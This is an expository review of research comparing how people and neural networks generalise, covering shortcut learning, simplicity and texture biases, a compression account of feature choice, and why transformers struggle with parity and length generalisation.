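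Later researchers made the choice of vocabulary testable. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) describes Bayesian models that combine logical operations from a library into candidate rules and score each rule against the examples. Changing the library changes which rules are short, so researchers can compare libraries by how well the resulting models match people's learning. These models had matched people far better than accounts based on similarity or typical examples.

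The models' task came from an experiment that Piantadosi and colleagues published in 2016. Participants saw sets of one to five objects and had to work out what an invented adjective such as "wudsy" meant. The word might mean "blue", or "blue or small, but not both". Its meaning could also depend on the other objects in the set, as in "the same shape as a yellow object". This last rule is easy to say in English, but it needs a way to express "there is an object such that", which Feldman's formulas lack.

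Loo and colleagues gave the same task to large language models, describing the objects in words. Across four experiments, the language models fitted human behaviour at least as well as the Bayesian models did, but the two kinds of model made qualitatively different predictions about which rules a learner infers. So a close match with people's answers on a set of objects does not prove that a model has learned the same rule.

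### One Boolean task for people and a network

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, compared the order in which people and a network learn. They asked 87 people to sort pictures of bees into good and bad ones. The eight bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs. Participants classified all eight in random order 48 times, with feedback after each answer. The researchers chose the sorting rules so that a guess based on a single feature, such as "short wings are good", was right more often than chance but not for every bee.

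They trained a network on the same rules, encoding each bee as three bits. The network had one hidden layer of 20 units and started from small random weights. Its results are averages over 1,000 training runs.

Both the people and the network took longer to learn the exceptions than the bees that every workable one-feature rule classified correctly. This suggests that both started with something like a one-feature rule and added the exceptions later.

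To check this, Rubruck and colleagues needed to know which function each learner was computing at each stage. They could determine the network's function from its outputs. People's answers are harder to interpret, because someone guessing at random can look like someone following a very complicated rule. The researchers therefore assumed that each person answered in one way for a while and then switched to another, and fitted a statistical model based on this assumption to each person's answers. The sensitivity of the inferred functions rose during learning, as it did for the network.

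After training, participants classified bees with one feature hidden and received no feedback. These bees were out of distribution because participants had always seen all three features before. The analysis covered only 20 people, all of whom had mastered a rule they could start learning from any of the three features. Those who had relied more on a feature during learning also relied more on it when classifying the new bees.

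If each category has four bees, as in Shepard's design, the only type of rule that fits this description is Type IV, or "majority". When one feature is hidden, the two visible ones determine the answer if they agree. If they disagree, even a person who knows the rule perfectly cannot tell the answer, and they may go by the feature they learned first. As with "first bit" and "second bit", simplicity does not predict which feature that will be.

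The experiment shows that people and a small network learn in a similar order. It does not compare how they generalise out of distribution, because the network was not tested on bees with a feature hidden.

### Rules and resemblance

A learner can also generalise without settling on a rule, by comparing each new case with the examples it has seen. Psychologists have found both *rule-based* and *exemplar-based* generalisation in people. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, devised a test that separates the two. Suppose a learner sees these examples:

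- a green diamond, called a "dax"
- a purple diamond, called a "fep"
- a purple circle, also called a "fep"

The learner must now name a green circle. The shortest rule that fits the examples is "green things are daxes", so a rule-based learner says "dax". The rule "green diamonds are daxes and everything else is a fep" also fits, but it uses both features. For an exemplar-based learner, the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep, so the learner is equally likely to say either.

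A learner might fail this test because it never learned to use colour. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore added a control in which the learner sees only the two diamonds. The green circle then resembles the dax in colour and neither example in shape, so both kinds of learner should label it "dax". Any drop in accuracy when the purple circle is added measures how far the learner relies on exemplars.

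The researchers trained a small text network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. When no training review contained the word, the network classified 84% of the test reviews correctly. They then added reviews with the word, all of which had the same sentiment, and tested the network on reviews that combined the word with the opposite sentiment. Its accuracy fell to 30%. A rule based on sentiment alone would have fitted the larger training set as well as the smaller one.

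Image networks behaved similarly. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to tell whether a photograph showed a man, using training data with no blond men, and then tested it on blond men. It was right 60% of the time when the training data included blond women and 75% of the time when it didn't. Removing these valid examples brought the network's behaviour closer to the simple rule.

Dasgupta and colleagues say that people typically give the rule-based answer in the green circle problem, but they did not test any people. Their results show that the networks departed from the rule most people would probably state, but do not measure a difference between networks and human learners.

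Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, gave transformers the same test in two ways. When a small transformer learned the examples through training, which stores them in its weights, it always followed the one-feature rule. When it received the examples in its input instead, it chose each label about half the time, as an exemplar-based learner would.

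A language model with 70 billion weights generalised partly by rules when it received the examples in its input. Smaller language models did so less, and the one with a billion weights behaved almost exactly like an exemplar-based learner. Chan and colleagues suggest that large models learn to generalise by rules from their input because they are trained on natural language, which is full of rule-like structure. In support, they found that a small transformer also generalised by rules from its input after training on problems that required it. A forecaster therefore needs to know more than the examples and the architecture, because the result may also depend on the model's size, its earlier training, and whether it receives the examples in training or in its input.

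### Shape and texture

The experimenters choose the features in the dax problem, but a learner given photographs can use anything in the pixels. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared people with networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A cat in an ordinary photograph has both the shape and the fur of a cat, so a network can learn the label from either.

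To separate shape from texture, the researchers used *style transfer*, a technique that redraws one image with the surface appearance of another. They made 1,280 images in which the two cues conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then chose one of 16 categories. The researchers asked them to click on the object they saw, without mentioning shape or texture. The full study had nine experiments, with 97 people and 48,560 trials.

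The table gives the share of answers that matched the shape, among those that matched either the shape or the texture. A substantial fraction of answers matched neither.

| Who classified the images | Chose the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Geirhos and colleagues then kept the same architecture but changed the training data, redrawing every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore depended on training data in which texture was enough to predict the label, and not on the architecture alone.

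Another experiment showed that texture is often enough to classify photographs. A network modified to use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of the redrawn images when it was trained and tested on those. Geirhos and colleagues compare the networks' reliance on texture to Occam's razor, since a network need not learn anything else if textures suffice. Recognising a patch of elephant skin requires only local information, whereas recognising an elephant's outline requires combining information from across the image. Most people, however, would not call the skin a simpler cue than the outline.

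*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) objects that the test images appear to contain much more texture than shape, partly because the texture also covers the background. When the researchers made the background white and then gradually restored its texture, a ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion. The preference also grew with the size of the object, since an object's area grows faster than its outline. The networks' percentages therefore depend on how the images were made. They still differ from the results for people, who chose the shape almost every time on the original images.

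The four networks date from 2012 to 2015, so their percentages are not estimates for current vision models, which have different architectures and training data. *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025) examines generalisation more broadly in newer models that handle both images and text. It tests, for example, whether a model fine-tuned to judge the stability of short towers of blocks can also judge taller towers, or blocks that look different. Across a range of datasets and models, the researchers found no evidence that fine-tuning alone produced robust generalisation. The study did not measure shape against texture, so it does not show whether newer models share the older networks' preference.

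### Invented words and unfamiliar tasks

Experience can also make people and networks differ when both receive the same sentences. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) taught people and language models an invented verb using sentences of the form "The ___ has always blorked the ___". People dragged nouns into the blanks and received feedback. In the first experiment, white things always did the blorking and red things were always blorked. The researchers chose this pattern because it fits no English verb they know of.

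At least two rules fit these sentences: white things do the blorking, or white things come before the verb. The rules give different answers for passive sentences such as "The ___ has always been blorked by the ___", because the thing that does the blorking comes last. People, who had seen no passive sentences with the verb, were about as accurate on these as on active ones. A statistical comparison favoured "no difference" by a factor of 16. After fine-tuning on the active sentences, all the language models did worse on the passive ones.

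The same thing happened in a second experiment with buildings as subjects and vehicles as objects, a pairing that fits a few less common verbs such as "shelter". Wilson and Frank conclude that the language models succeeded only when they could give the new verb a meaning similar to an existing verb's. Their third experiment made this easiest by using people and drinks, which fit common verbs such as "drink" and "sip". The largest model had about three billion weights, which is small by current standards, so larger models might do better.

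Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, gave people and fine-tuned language models the same unfamiliar inputs and found a similar gap. People generalised robustly, while the models largely failed to and relied more on their priors. The people who did best had actively formed efficient ways of representing the task, which helped them learn it and generalise.

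*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) also found differences, using larger models. It tested people and models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on an alchemy task. GPT-5 did better than people during the learning phase, but its performance dropped in the test that followed. Most models scored below people in that test, both on problems like those in the learning phase and on out-of-distribution ones. People averaged 0.64 on the familiar problems but only 0.15 on the out-of-distribution ones. Claude did much better on a version of the task with a different meaning but the same structure and answer format, although a person judging only the logical structure would have called the two versions equally simple.

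### Learning a task and predicting a network

People and networks agree most closely on small logical tasks, where the experimenter supplies the features. A person sees bees that differ in only three ways, and the network receives those three differences as bits, so both start with the same short list of candidate rules. With photographs or verbs, the experimenter does not supply the features, so each learner has to draw on what it has already learned. However, supplying the features does not guarantee agreement. Dasgupta and colleagues trained networks on points with two coordinates, only one of which determined the label, and the other still affected the networks' answers.

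None of these experiments asked people to predict what a network would do. The participants who clicked on "cat" were reporting what they saw. If someone had explained how the network was trained, some of them might have predicted that it would answer "elephant". A difference between human and network learning leads to a wrong forecast only if the forecaster expects the network to learn as a person would.

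Many researchers seem to have expected something like this of vision networks. Geirhos and colleagues describe a widely accepted view that these networks combine edges into parts, and parts into the shapes of whole objects. The experiment with contradictory cues counted against this view.

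## Networks offered two features that both fit

It is hard to say why the networks in the previous section preferred texture to shape, because nobody chose how informative each would be in the training photographs. Researchers can get more control by building a dataset in which two features each predict the label, then testing which one a network uses.

*Shortcut learning* occurs when a network relies on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in training but fails on the inputs that matter later. For example, most photographs of ducks have water in the background, so a network can learn to recognise water and will then misclassify a duck on a lawn.

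### Scrambling one feature at a time

To find out which feature a trained network uses, researchers replace the value of one feature in each test example with the value from another example chosen at random. The new values still look normal, but they no longer predict the label. Accuracy falls to chance if the network relied on that feature and stays the same if it didn't use it.

In the three-bit example, the first two bits agreed throughout training. Suppose we scramble the second bit in test data where half the labels are 1. A network that learned "first bit" is still always right, while one that learned "second bit" falls to 50% accuracy. A network that learned "first and second" falls to 75% whichever of the two bits we scramble, so an intermediate score suggests that the network uses both.

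Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, applied this method to images that joined a digit to a photograph, like those in the earlier experiment on activation functions. Every image in one class combined a zero with a car, and every image in the other combined a one with a truck. They trained four standard image networks and scored each on how well it separated the classes, where guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The networks scored between 0.50 and 0.52 when the digits were scrambled, but all four still scored 1.00 when the photographs were scrambled.

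The networks could have learned to use the photographs. When Shah and colleagues trained one of them on the photographs alone, it reached 95.4% accuracy. But when a digit was also available, scrambling the photographs did not even change how confident the networks were.

Shah and colleagues also used lists of numbers, which let them define simplicity exactly. Their measure is the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as possible. If one class has positive values of a feature and the other has negative values, a single cut at zero is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, the boundary needs four cuts. Networks given one single-cut feature used only that feature, even when they were also given 249 five-band features.

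The networks preferred the simple feature even when it was less reliable. In one experiment it could predict only 95% of the labels, while each of the complex features, now with seven bands, could predict all of them. The networks relied on the simple feature and were right about 95% of the time on new examples. When the simple feature was removed, they reached 100% with the same amount of data.

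Someone relying on intuitive judgements of simplicity would probably have predicted all of these results. Most people would say that it is easier to tell a zero from a one than a car from a truck, and that one cut is simpler than four. However, Shah and colleagues deliberately chose features that differed greatly in complexity, and later work found that the outcome also depends on things other than simplicity.

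### The effect of the training method

One of these is the *optimiser*, the procedure that turns errors on the training examples into changes to the weights. Shah and colleagues tried three optimisers, including SGD and a popular alternative called Adam, on their lists of numbers and found no difference. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) did find a difference on images. In one task, images of zeros had a small red patch in the corner, while ones and twos had a green patch. When they swapped the colours at test time, a network trained with SGD was right 66.6% of the time, and one trained with Adam 86%.

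Vasudeva and colleagues' explanation starts from the gradient, which measures how much the error would change if each weight were adjusted slightly. SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so weights connected to a feature with a strong signal grow fastest. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size, so weights with small gradients change by about as much as weights with large ones. The researchers prove that this difference can change what a small network learns. Gradient descent learns a straight boundary based on one feature, while a simplified version of Adam learns a bent boundary based on two.

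They also repeated the experiment with digits and photographs, this time with the digit matching the label in only 95% of the training images. They grouped the test images by what the digit and the photograph each indicated. The network trained with SGD was 0.8% accurate on its worst group, and the one trained with Adam was 14.2% accurate on its worst group. Both networks therefore still followed the digit in most cases where it disagreed with the photograph.

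The researchers then refitted only the last layer of each network, using data in which the digit no longer predicted the label. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam. The earlier layers had evidently extracted a good deal of information about the photographs that the original last layer hardly used. Scrambling a feature shows whether it affects a network's answers, but a network can represent a feature without using it, and a little more training may be enough for the network to start using it.

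Training can also make a network extract more information about the neglected feature. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks on similar images in successive rounds, with a constraint meant to make them learn different features. The middle layers of networks from later rounds contained substantially more information about the photographs.

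### Theory for one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues proved, for one very specific dataset, that a network with a single hidden layer relies on one feature to the exclusion of the rest. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended the result to a broad class of datasets. They assume that the features vary independently within each class, and that exactly one feature separates the classes with a single cut. Other features may also separate the classes perfectly, but only with more than one cut.

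Under some technical conditions, the trained network depends only on the single-cut feature, however many other features there are. The proof uses an earlier result about very wide networks. Of all the functions such a network can compute with weights of a fixed total size, training leads to the one with the highest confidence on its least certain example. A rule with one cut gives higher confidence for the same total weight than a rule that bends.

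The theorem assumes a very wide network and starting weights in a range that allows feature learning. Morwani and colleagues say that nobody understands the training of deeper networks well enough to extend the proof to them.

They also devised a form of scrambling for real images, where nobody has labelled the features. They looked for a small set of directions in the input data that were enough to determine the network's answer. The answer had to stay the same when everything outside those directions was replaced with data from another example. If a second network can learn the task from the rest of the input, the first network did not use all the useful features. They found this pattern on two image datasets, including Waterbirds, which shows land and water birds on land and water backgrounds.

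### How available a feature is

In a new case, a forecaster has to decide which feature is simpler, and the measures of simplicity do not always agree. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) adds more measures to those already described, such as how easily a feature can be read off an untrained network, but expects them to agree in most practical cases. Even when the measures agree, two equally simple features can have very different effects on a network.

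Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how often the feature indicates the correct label. *Availability* is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input and use it. Their experiments started with two hidden numbers, and the sign of each indicated the label. They spread each number across the network's 100 inputs and added the two patterns together. To make one feature more available, they multiplied its pattern by a constant.

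Multiplying a feature to amplify it does not change the rule as a person would state it. "The label is 1 if this number is positive" is the same rule whether the number is in metres or millimetres. But when both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on it even when it was right less often than the other feature. Adding layers increased this effect, which was much weaker in networks without a non-linear activation function.

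When both features are informative, some reliance on each is sensible. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, and counted as bias only how much more the network relied on the more available feature than that classifier did.

They also derived an approximate formula for very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If a is the amplification of a feature and μ measures how far apart the two classes are on it, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product

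a × μ

This formula shows how amplification can make up for unreliability. In the paper's setup, μ is about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. The less reliable feature has the larger product once its amplification is about 1.24 times as high as the other's. A feature that is right only 60% of the time has a μ of about 0.25 and would need about five times the amplification to match the 90% feature. The derivation uses several approximations, so these numbers are only illustrative for real networks.

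In images, size has a similar effect to amplification. Hermann and colleagues made images of a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape indicating the label. A standard image network relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable guide. On Waterbirds, they found that networks depended on the background more than its reliability justified. Making the bird larger, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour all helped the networks classify birds in the "wrong" surroundings, though none of these changes makes the rule "look at the bird" simpler to state.

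Measuring availability in an existing dataset is harder than setting it in an artificial one. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label, so the measure does not fully separate availability from correlation. The measure can also miss a shortcut that the network learns later than the others.

### Paying for a rule in bits

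Predictivity and simplicity often pull in opposite directions, and a forecaster needs some way to weigh one against the other. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose doing so with description length. Suppose two people have the same set of inputs, but only one of them has the labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender can transmit a rule, followed by whatever information the receiver needs to correct the rule's mistakes. For N examples, the expected total is

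description length of the rule + N × average bits per label to correct it

As with the local learning coefficient, more data makes errors matter more relative to complexity, which here is a fixed penalty. Marty and colleagues hypothesise that a network behaves as if it chose the rule with the lowest total penalty.

In an invented example, a shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and gets 10% of the labels wrong. Correcting its errors takes −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits per example. A full rule takes 500 bits to describe and makes no errors. The sender could also list the labels without a rule, using one bit each, which corresponds to memorising them. The table gives the total number of bits for each method.

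| Number of examples | List of labels | Shortcut | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 29 | 500 |
| 100 | 100 | 67 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 489 | 500 |
| 1,100 | 1,100 | 536 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,710 | 500 |

With 20 examples, listing the labels gives the shortest description. The shortcut gives a shorter one from about 38 examples, and the full rule gives the shortest from (500 − 20)/0.469, or about 1,020 examples. If the shortcut were wrong on only 1% of labels, its description would remain the shortest until about 5,900 examples. If it were never wrong, its description would stay shorter than the full rule's however much data there was. The digits in the original experiment by Shah and colleagues were never wrong, so on this account a larger dataset would not have led the networks to use the photographs.

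To apply the formula to a real network, Marty and colleagues need a description length that suits the network rather than a person or a programming language. They base it on how quickly the network learns, so a rule counts as simple if the network learns it from few examples. They train the network on a small number of examples, measure how many bits it would take to correct its predictions on the next batch, add that batch to the training data and repeat. The description length is the total number of extra bits needed before the network's predictions stop improving. If a network guesses at random for its first 500 examples and then gets every label right, the rule it learned has a description length of 500 bits.

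### Colours, digits and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the compression account on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell digits below five from the rest. In one set of experiments, the digit always determined the label, while its colour predicted the label less reliably, 75% of the time in the main example. The account predicts that networks will use colour when they have few examples and the digit's shape when they have many. The trained networks made this switch, and they made it with fewer examples when colour was less reliable.

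In another set, more data made the networks rely less on the digit. The researchers gave 15% of the images the wrong label for their digit. They also split the images into two equal groups and reversed the meaning of the colours between them, so colour alone could not predict the label. But a watermark in the last column of pixels revealed which group each image belonged to. A network that memorised all 100 watermarks could combine them with the colours to predict every label, including the wrong ones. Networks relied mostly on the digit when they had a moderate amount of data, but with more data they switched to the watermarks, which would be useless on images from a new source. Increasing the number of different watermarks delayed the switch.

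Across the experiments, the dataset sizes at which the account predicted a switch had a correlation of 0.976 with the actual ones. This strongly supports the account, but the networks were small, with two hidden layers, and the features were easy to separate. The networks also switched gradually, because a network can rely partly on each feature, whereas the account currently allows only one at a time.

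The predictions also required a lot of information. To calculate the cost of each feature, Marty and colleagues trained networks on versions of the data in which only that feature was informative. This required knowing about the watermarks, and even someone who knew about them would have had to guess the cost without training the networks.

### More of the same data

If the compression account is even roughly right, the rule a network learns depends on the amount of data as well as the kind. In the invented case, a forecaster who ranks the rules by simplicity alone will always predict the shortcut, and will be wrong once the dataset has more than about a thousand examples. For the same reason, a developer who sees a model learn the shortcut in a trial run on 500 examples may wrongly conclude that it would also learn the shortcut from 50,000 examples of the same kind.

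More data favours the rule that predicts the training labels best, so the forecaster also cannot assume that a larger dataset brings the network closer to the rule people intended. The best predictor was the intended rule in the experiments with colour, but it was a set of memorised patterns in those with watermarks.

Pretraining may move the switching point. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already contains much of the structure that a complex rule needs, so learning the rule takes fewer bits. If pretraining reduced the bits needed for the full rule in the invented case from 500 to 100, the switch would come after about 170 examples. They did not test this, and pretraining could also reduce the bits needed for a shortcut.

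Paren's experiments support the idea that the amount of data affects which feature a network uses, but add a complication. In his datasets, each feature is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden half of those bits contains an odd number of ones. Longer strings make a feature less available, and random errors make it less predictive. When the data contained two such features, both a transformer and a simpler network used the more predictive one whenever there were at least 80,000 examples.

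For the transformer, this result depended on training longer when there was more data. In an experiment with a single 18-bit feature, Paren fixed the number of training steps at 10,000. The transformer reached 76% accuracy on new examples after training on 8,000 examples, but only 50% after training on 80,000. With the larger dataset, it did no better than guessing even on the training examples, so it had not learned some other rule from them. When Paren allowed ten times as many steps for the 80,000 examples, the transformer got every test example right. A forecast based on the number of examples therefore also has to account for how long the network will train on them.

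## Rules that are obvious to people and hard for networks

Paren's transformer had to learn whether certain bits contained an odd number of ones. This rule, *parity*, takes one short sentence to state, and anyone who can count can apply it to a string of any length. It was the hardest of Shepard's six types for people to learn from examples, but someone ranking candidate rules by how simple they sound would put it among the simplest. Transformers often fail to learn it at all, and they fail on several other rules that most people would consider trivial.

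### Sensitivity

Parity is unusual because its answer depends on every bit of every input. *Average sensitivity*, the last column in the table of Shepard's six types, captures this dependence. As a formula for strings of n bits, it is

as(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ (number of bits of x whose flip changes f(x))

On three bits, parity scores 3 because flipping any bit changes the answer. Majority scores (6 × 2)/8 = 1.5 because two of the three possible flips change the answer for six of the eight inputs, and no flip changes it for 000 or 111.

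The difference in sensitivity grows with the length of the string. The sensitivity of "majority" grows only with the square root of the length, because flipping one bit changes the answer only when the ones and zeros are almost balanced.

| Rule | 3 bits | 101 bits |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 1.5 | about 8 |
| Parity | 3 | 101 |

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) measured the sensitivity of transformers and LSTMs in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. When the researchers drew the weights at random from a wide range, transformers were far more likely than LSTMs to compute functions of low sensitivity. With the starting weights used in practice, both types had low sensitivity, but transformers had lower sensitivity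 than LSTMs.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels, so there was no rule to find. Both began with functions of low sensitivity and moved towards more sensitive ones as they fitted more of the labels. Once both had fitted every label, the transformers' functions were much less sensitive than the LSTMs'.

A bias towards low sensitivity can make the rule that people find simpler the harder one for a network to learn. Suppose the label depends on whether four particular bits out of 40 contain an odd number of ones. This rule takes longer to state than parity over all 40 bits, because specifying which of the 91,390 possible sets of four matters takes about 16 extra bits of description. But its average sensitivity is only 4, compared with 40 for full parity. On rules that depend on only a few bits, Bhattamishra's transformers generalised almost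 perfectly, even when 10% of the training labels were wrong. The LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and did poorly on new strings.

### Why sensitive functions are hard to reach

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this bias by examining how slight changes to a transformer's weights affect it. A transformer combines information from different positions through *attention*, which takes a weighted average. If the average covers n positions evenly, flipping one bit changes it by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the transformer has to reverse its answer in response to that small change, whichever bit was flipped.

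The network must therefore magnify very small differences. It can do so with large weights, or with layer normalisation, whose rescaling magnifies differences between nearly equal numbers. Either way, it becomes fragile, because small changes to the weights now have large effects too. Hahn and Rofin prove that when a sufficiently wide transformer computes a function f with outputs of 1 and −1, a tiny random change to its weights changes its outputs on very long inputs by an average squared amount of at least about

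as(f)/n

Flipping one random bit of the input always changes its parity, however long the input is, but the chance that it changes the majority falls towards zero as the input gets longer. The weights that compute parity on long strings are therefore isolated points, surrounded by weights that compute something else, and training in small steps is unlikely to find them.

Their experiments agreed with the theory. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and then disturbed the weights. For parity, the damage grew steadily with the length of the string. For "majority" and "first bit", it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. They also generated random functions on ten bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings, and let them label the rest. The learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones, especially when there were few examples. However,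 the theorem only covers very long inputs and a type of transformer in which every position can see the whole string, unlike in most language models. It also describes the weights that training would have to reach, but not how training would reach them.

Transformers can compute parity, but training does not always find the weights that do it. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no single-layer transformer can compute parity at every length, but constructs a four-layer one that can, using only realistic components. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer transformers on 65,536 examples of eight-bit parity. There are only 256 such strings, so the networks saw the same ones repeatedly, yet their accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1% across five runs,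 where guessing would give about 50%. However, some of Hahn and Rofin's transformers did learn parity on 25-bit strings, so a forecaster would have to know the training set-up as well as the rule.

Parity becomes much easier if the model writes down intermediate results in a *scratchpad*. After each bit, the model writes whether the number of ones so far is odd. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next bit, so its sensitivity is at most 2 however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin found that transformers with a scratchpad remained robust to small changes in their weights even at lengths of around 300. Most people would see the scratchpad as a way of keeping track and say the rule is the same with or without it.

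### Longer inputs than in training

A person who can add three-digit numbers can also add thirty-digit numbers, but a network often fails on inputs longer than any in its training data. Success on such inputs is called *length generalisation*. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained transformers on ordinary addition and on parity. On inputs five or more symbols longer than those in training, the models did no better than chance.

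On other tasks, the same kind of transformer had no such trouble. One trained to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 steps could do so almost perfectly in sequences of 100. Models trained to copy sequences of up to 40 symbols, all different, could copy sequences of 50. But when the sequences contained only two symbols, each appearing many times, models trained on short sequences could not copy longer ones.

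Both copying tasks follow the same instruction, "write the sequence again", but when no symbol repeats, a transformer can choose each symbol by looking up the previous one. To continue a copy of "a c d b" after writing "c", it can find the earlier "c" and write the symbol that followed it, "d". This works at any length. In "a b a a b", however, "a" is sometimes followed by "b" and sometimes by "a", so the model has to keep track of its exact position.

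To make such differences predictable, Zhou and colleagues defined RASP-L, a programming language whose operations match what a transformer can easily learn to do. Each line of a program acts on all positions of the input at once. Programs have no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

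Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The training data must also be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training inputs. For instance, models trained on counting sequences that all had the same length did not generalise to other lengths. Counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying different symbols all have short programs, and models generalised on all four. They could not find a simple program for ordinary addition, parity or copying with repeated symbols.

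The conjecture is based on a simple model of learning in which a transformer learns the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. This is the familiar rule of thumb, except that it measures simplicity by description length in a language chosen to suit the network instead of by a person's intuition.

### The same sum, written backwards

How hard addition is for a language model depends on how the numbers are written. 457 + 542 is 999, but 458 + 542 is 1000, so changing the last digit of one number can change every digit of the answer. A language model writes from left to right, so before it writes the first digit it must work out whether a carry will run through all the columns. Reversing the digits removes this problem. The second sum becomes 854 + 245 = 0001, and the model can write each digit using only the two digits in that column and the carry from the previous one. *Transformers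 Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) points out that schools also teach addition in this order.

Zhou and colleagues trained models on addition with the answer's digits in either normal or reversed order. They also put a letter before each digit so that the model could match up the columns. For example, 54 + 37 = 91 becomes a5b4 + a3b7 = b1a9 when the answer is reversed. On sums of two random numbers, models generalised to longer inputs in either order. The researchers then tested 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. Most models trained on reversed answers with more than 40 digits solved these sums perfectly, while models trained on answers in the normal order failed.

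Random sums did not reveal the problem because long carries are rare in them. An incoming carry passes through a column only if the two digits in it add up to 9, which happens one time in ten, so it passes through five columns in a row only one time in 100,000. A model that looks just a few columns ahead will therefore get nearly every random sum right, and nothing in the training data pushes it to learn the full rule. When Zhou and colleagues included many sums with long carries in the training data, models generalised in the normal order too. The normal order has a RASP-L program, but it is much longer than the one for reversed answers.

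A person shown the two formats would say both are addition and would probably find the reversed one harder to read. Intuition can also mislead people who try to help a model. A scratchpad designed for the task of finding the most frequent symbol seems natural to people but has no short RASP-L program. Models that used it did worse on longer sequences than models that gave the answer directly.

Success in this area has also been fragile. The 2024 paper on robustness describes an earlier experiment in which random spaces between digits let models trained on 10-digit sums add 11-digit numbers, but the improvement faded on longer ones.

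### From a conjecture to a theory

RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so when a forecaster found no program for a task, nobody could prove that none existed. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, addressed this with a version of C-RASP, a fully defined language whose main operation counts how many positions so far meet some condition. To check whether a string has more a's than b's, a program counts each and compares the totals. For parity, a program can easily count the ones, but the language has no way to test whether an arbitrary total is odd. Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program computes parity.

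They also prove a guarantee for an idealised learner that sees every input up to a certain length and picks a transformer that fits them and is close to the simplest possible. The measure of simplicity combines the number of layers, the size and precision of the weights, and a penalty on attention between distant positions. If a task has a C-RASP program, this learner will generalise to inputs twice as long once the training inputs are long enough. The guarantee doesn't cover adding n-digit numbers or copying arbitrary strings.

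Researchers tested the theory on real transformers using 17 simple rules about strings, training on lengths up to 50 and testing on lengths up to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the rules and proved that the other four had none. The transformers generalised to the longer strings on the 13 rules with programs, but failed on the other four. One of those four is very simple to a person: in a string of a's, b's and e's, the last symbol other than "e" must be "b".

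*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a task with a short program may still be hard to learn, because a large transformer with random weights mixes many computations together and may not find the one the program describes. It also predicts that some ordinary transformers can learn parity over the whole string, even though RASP-L has no short program for it.

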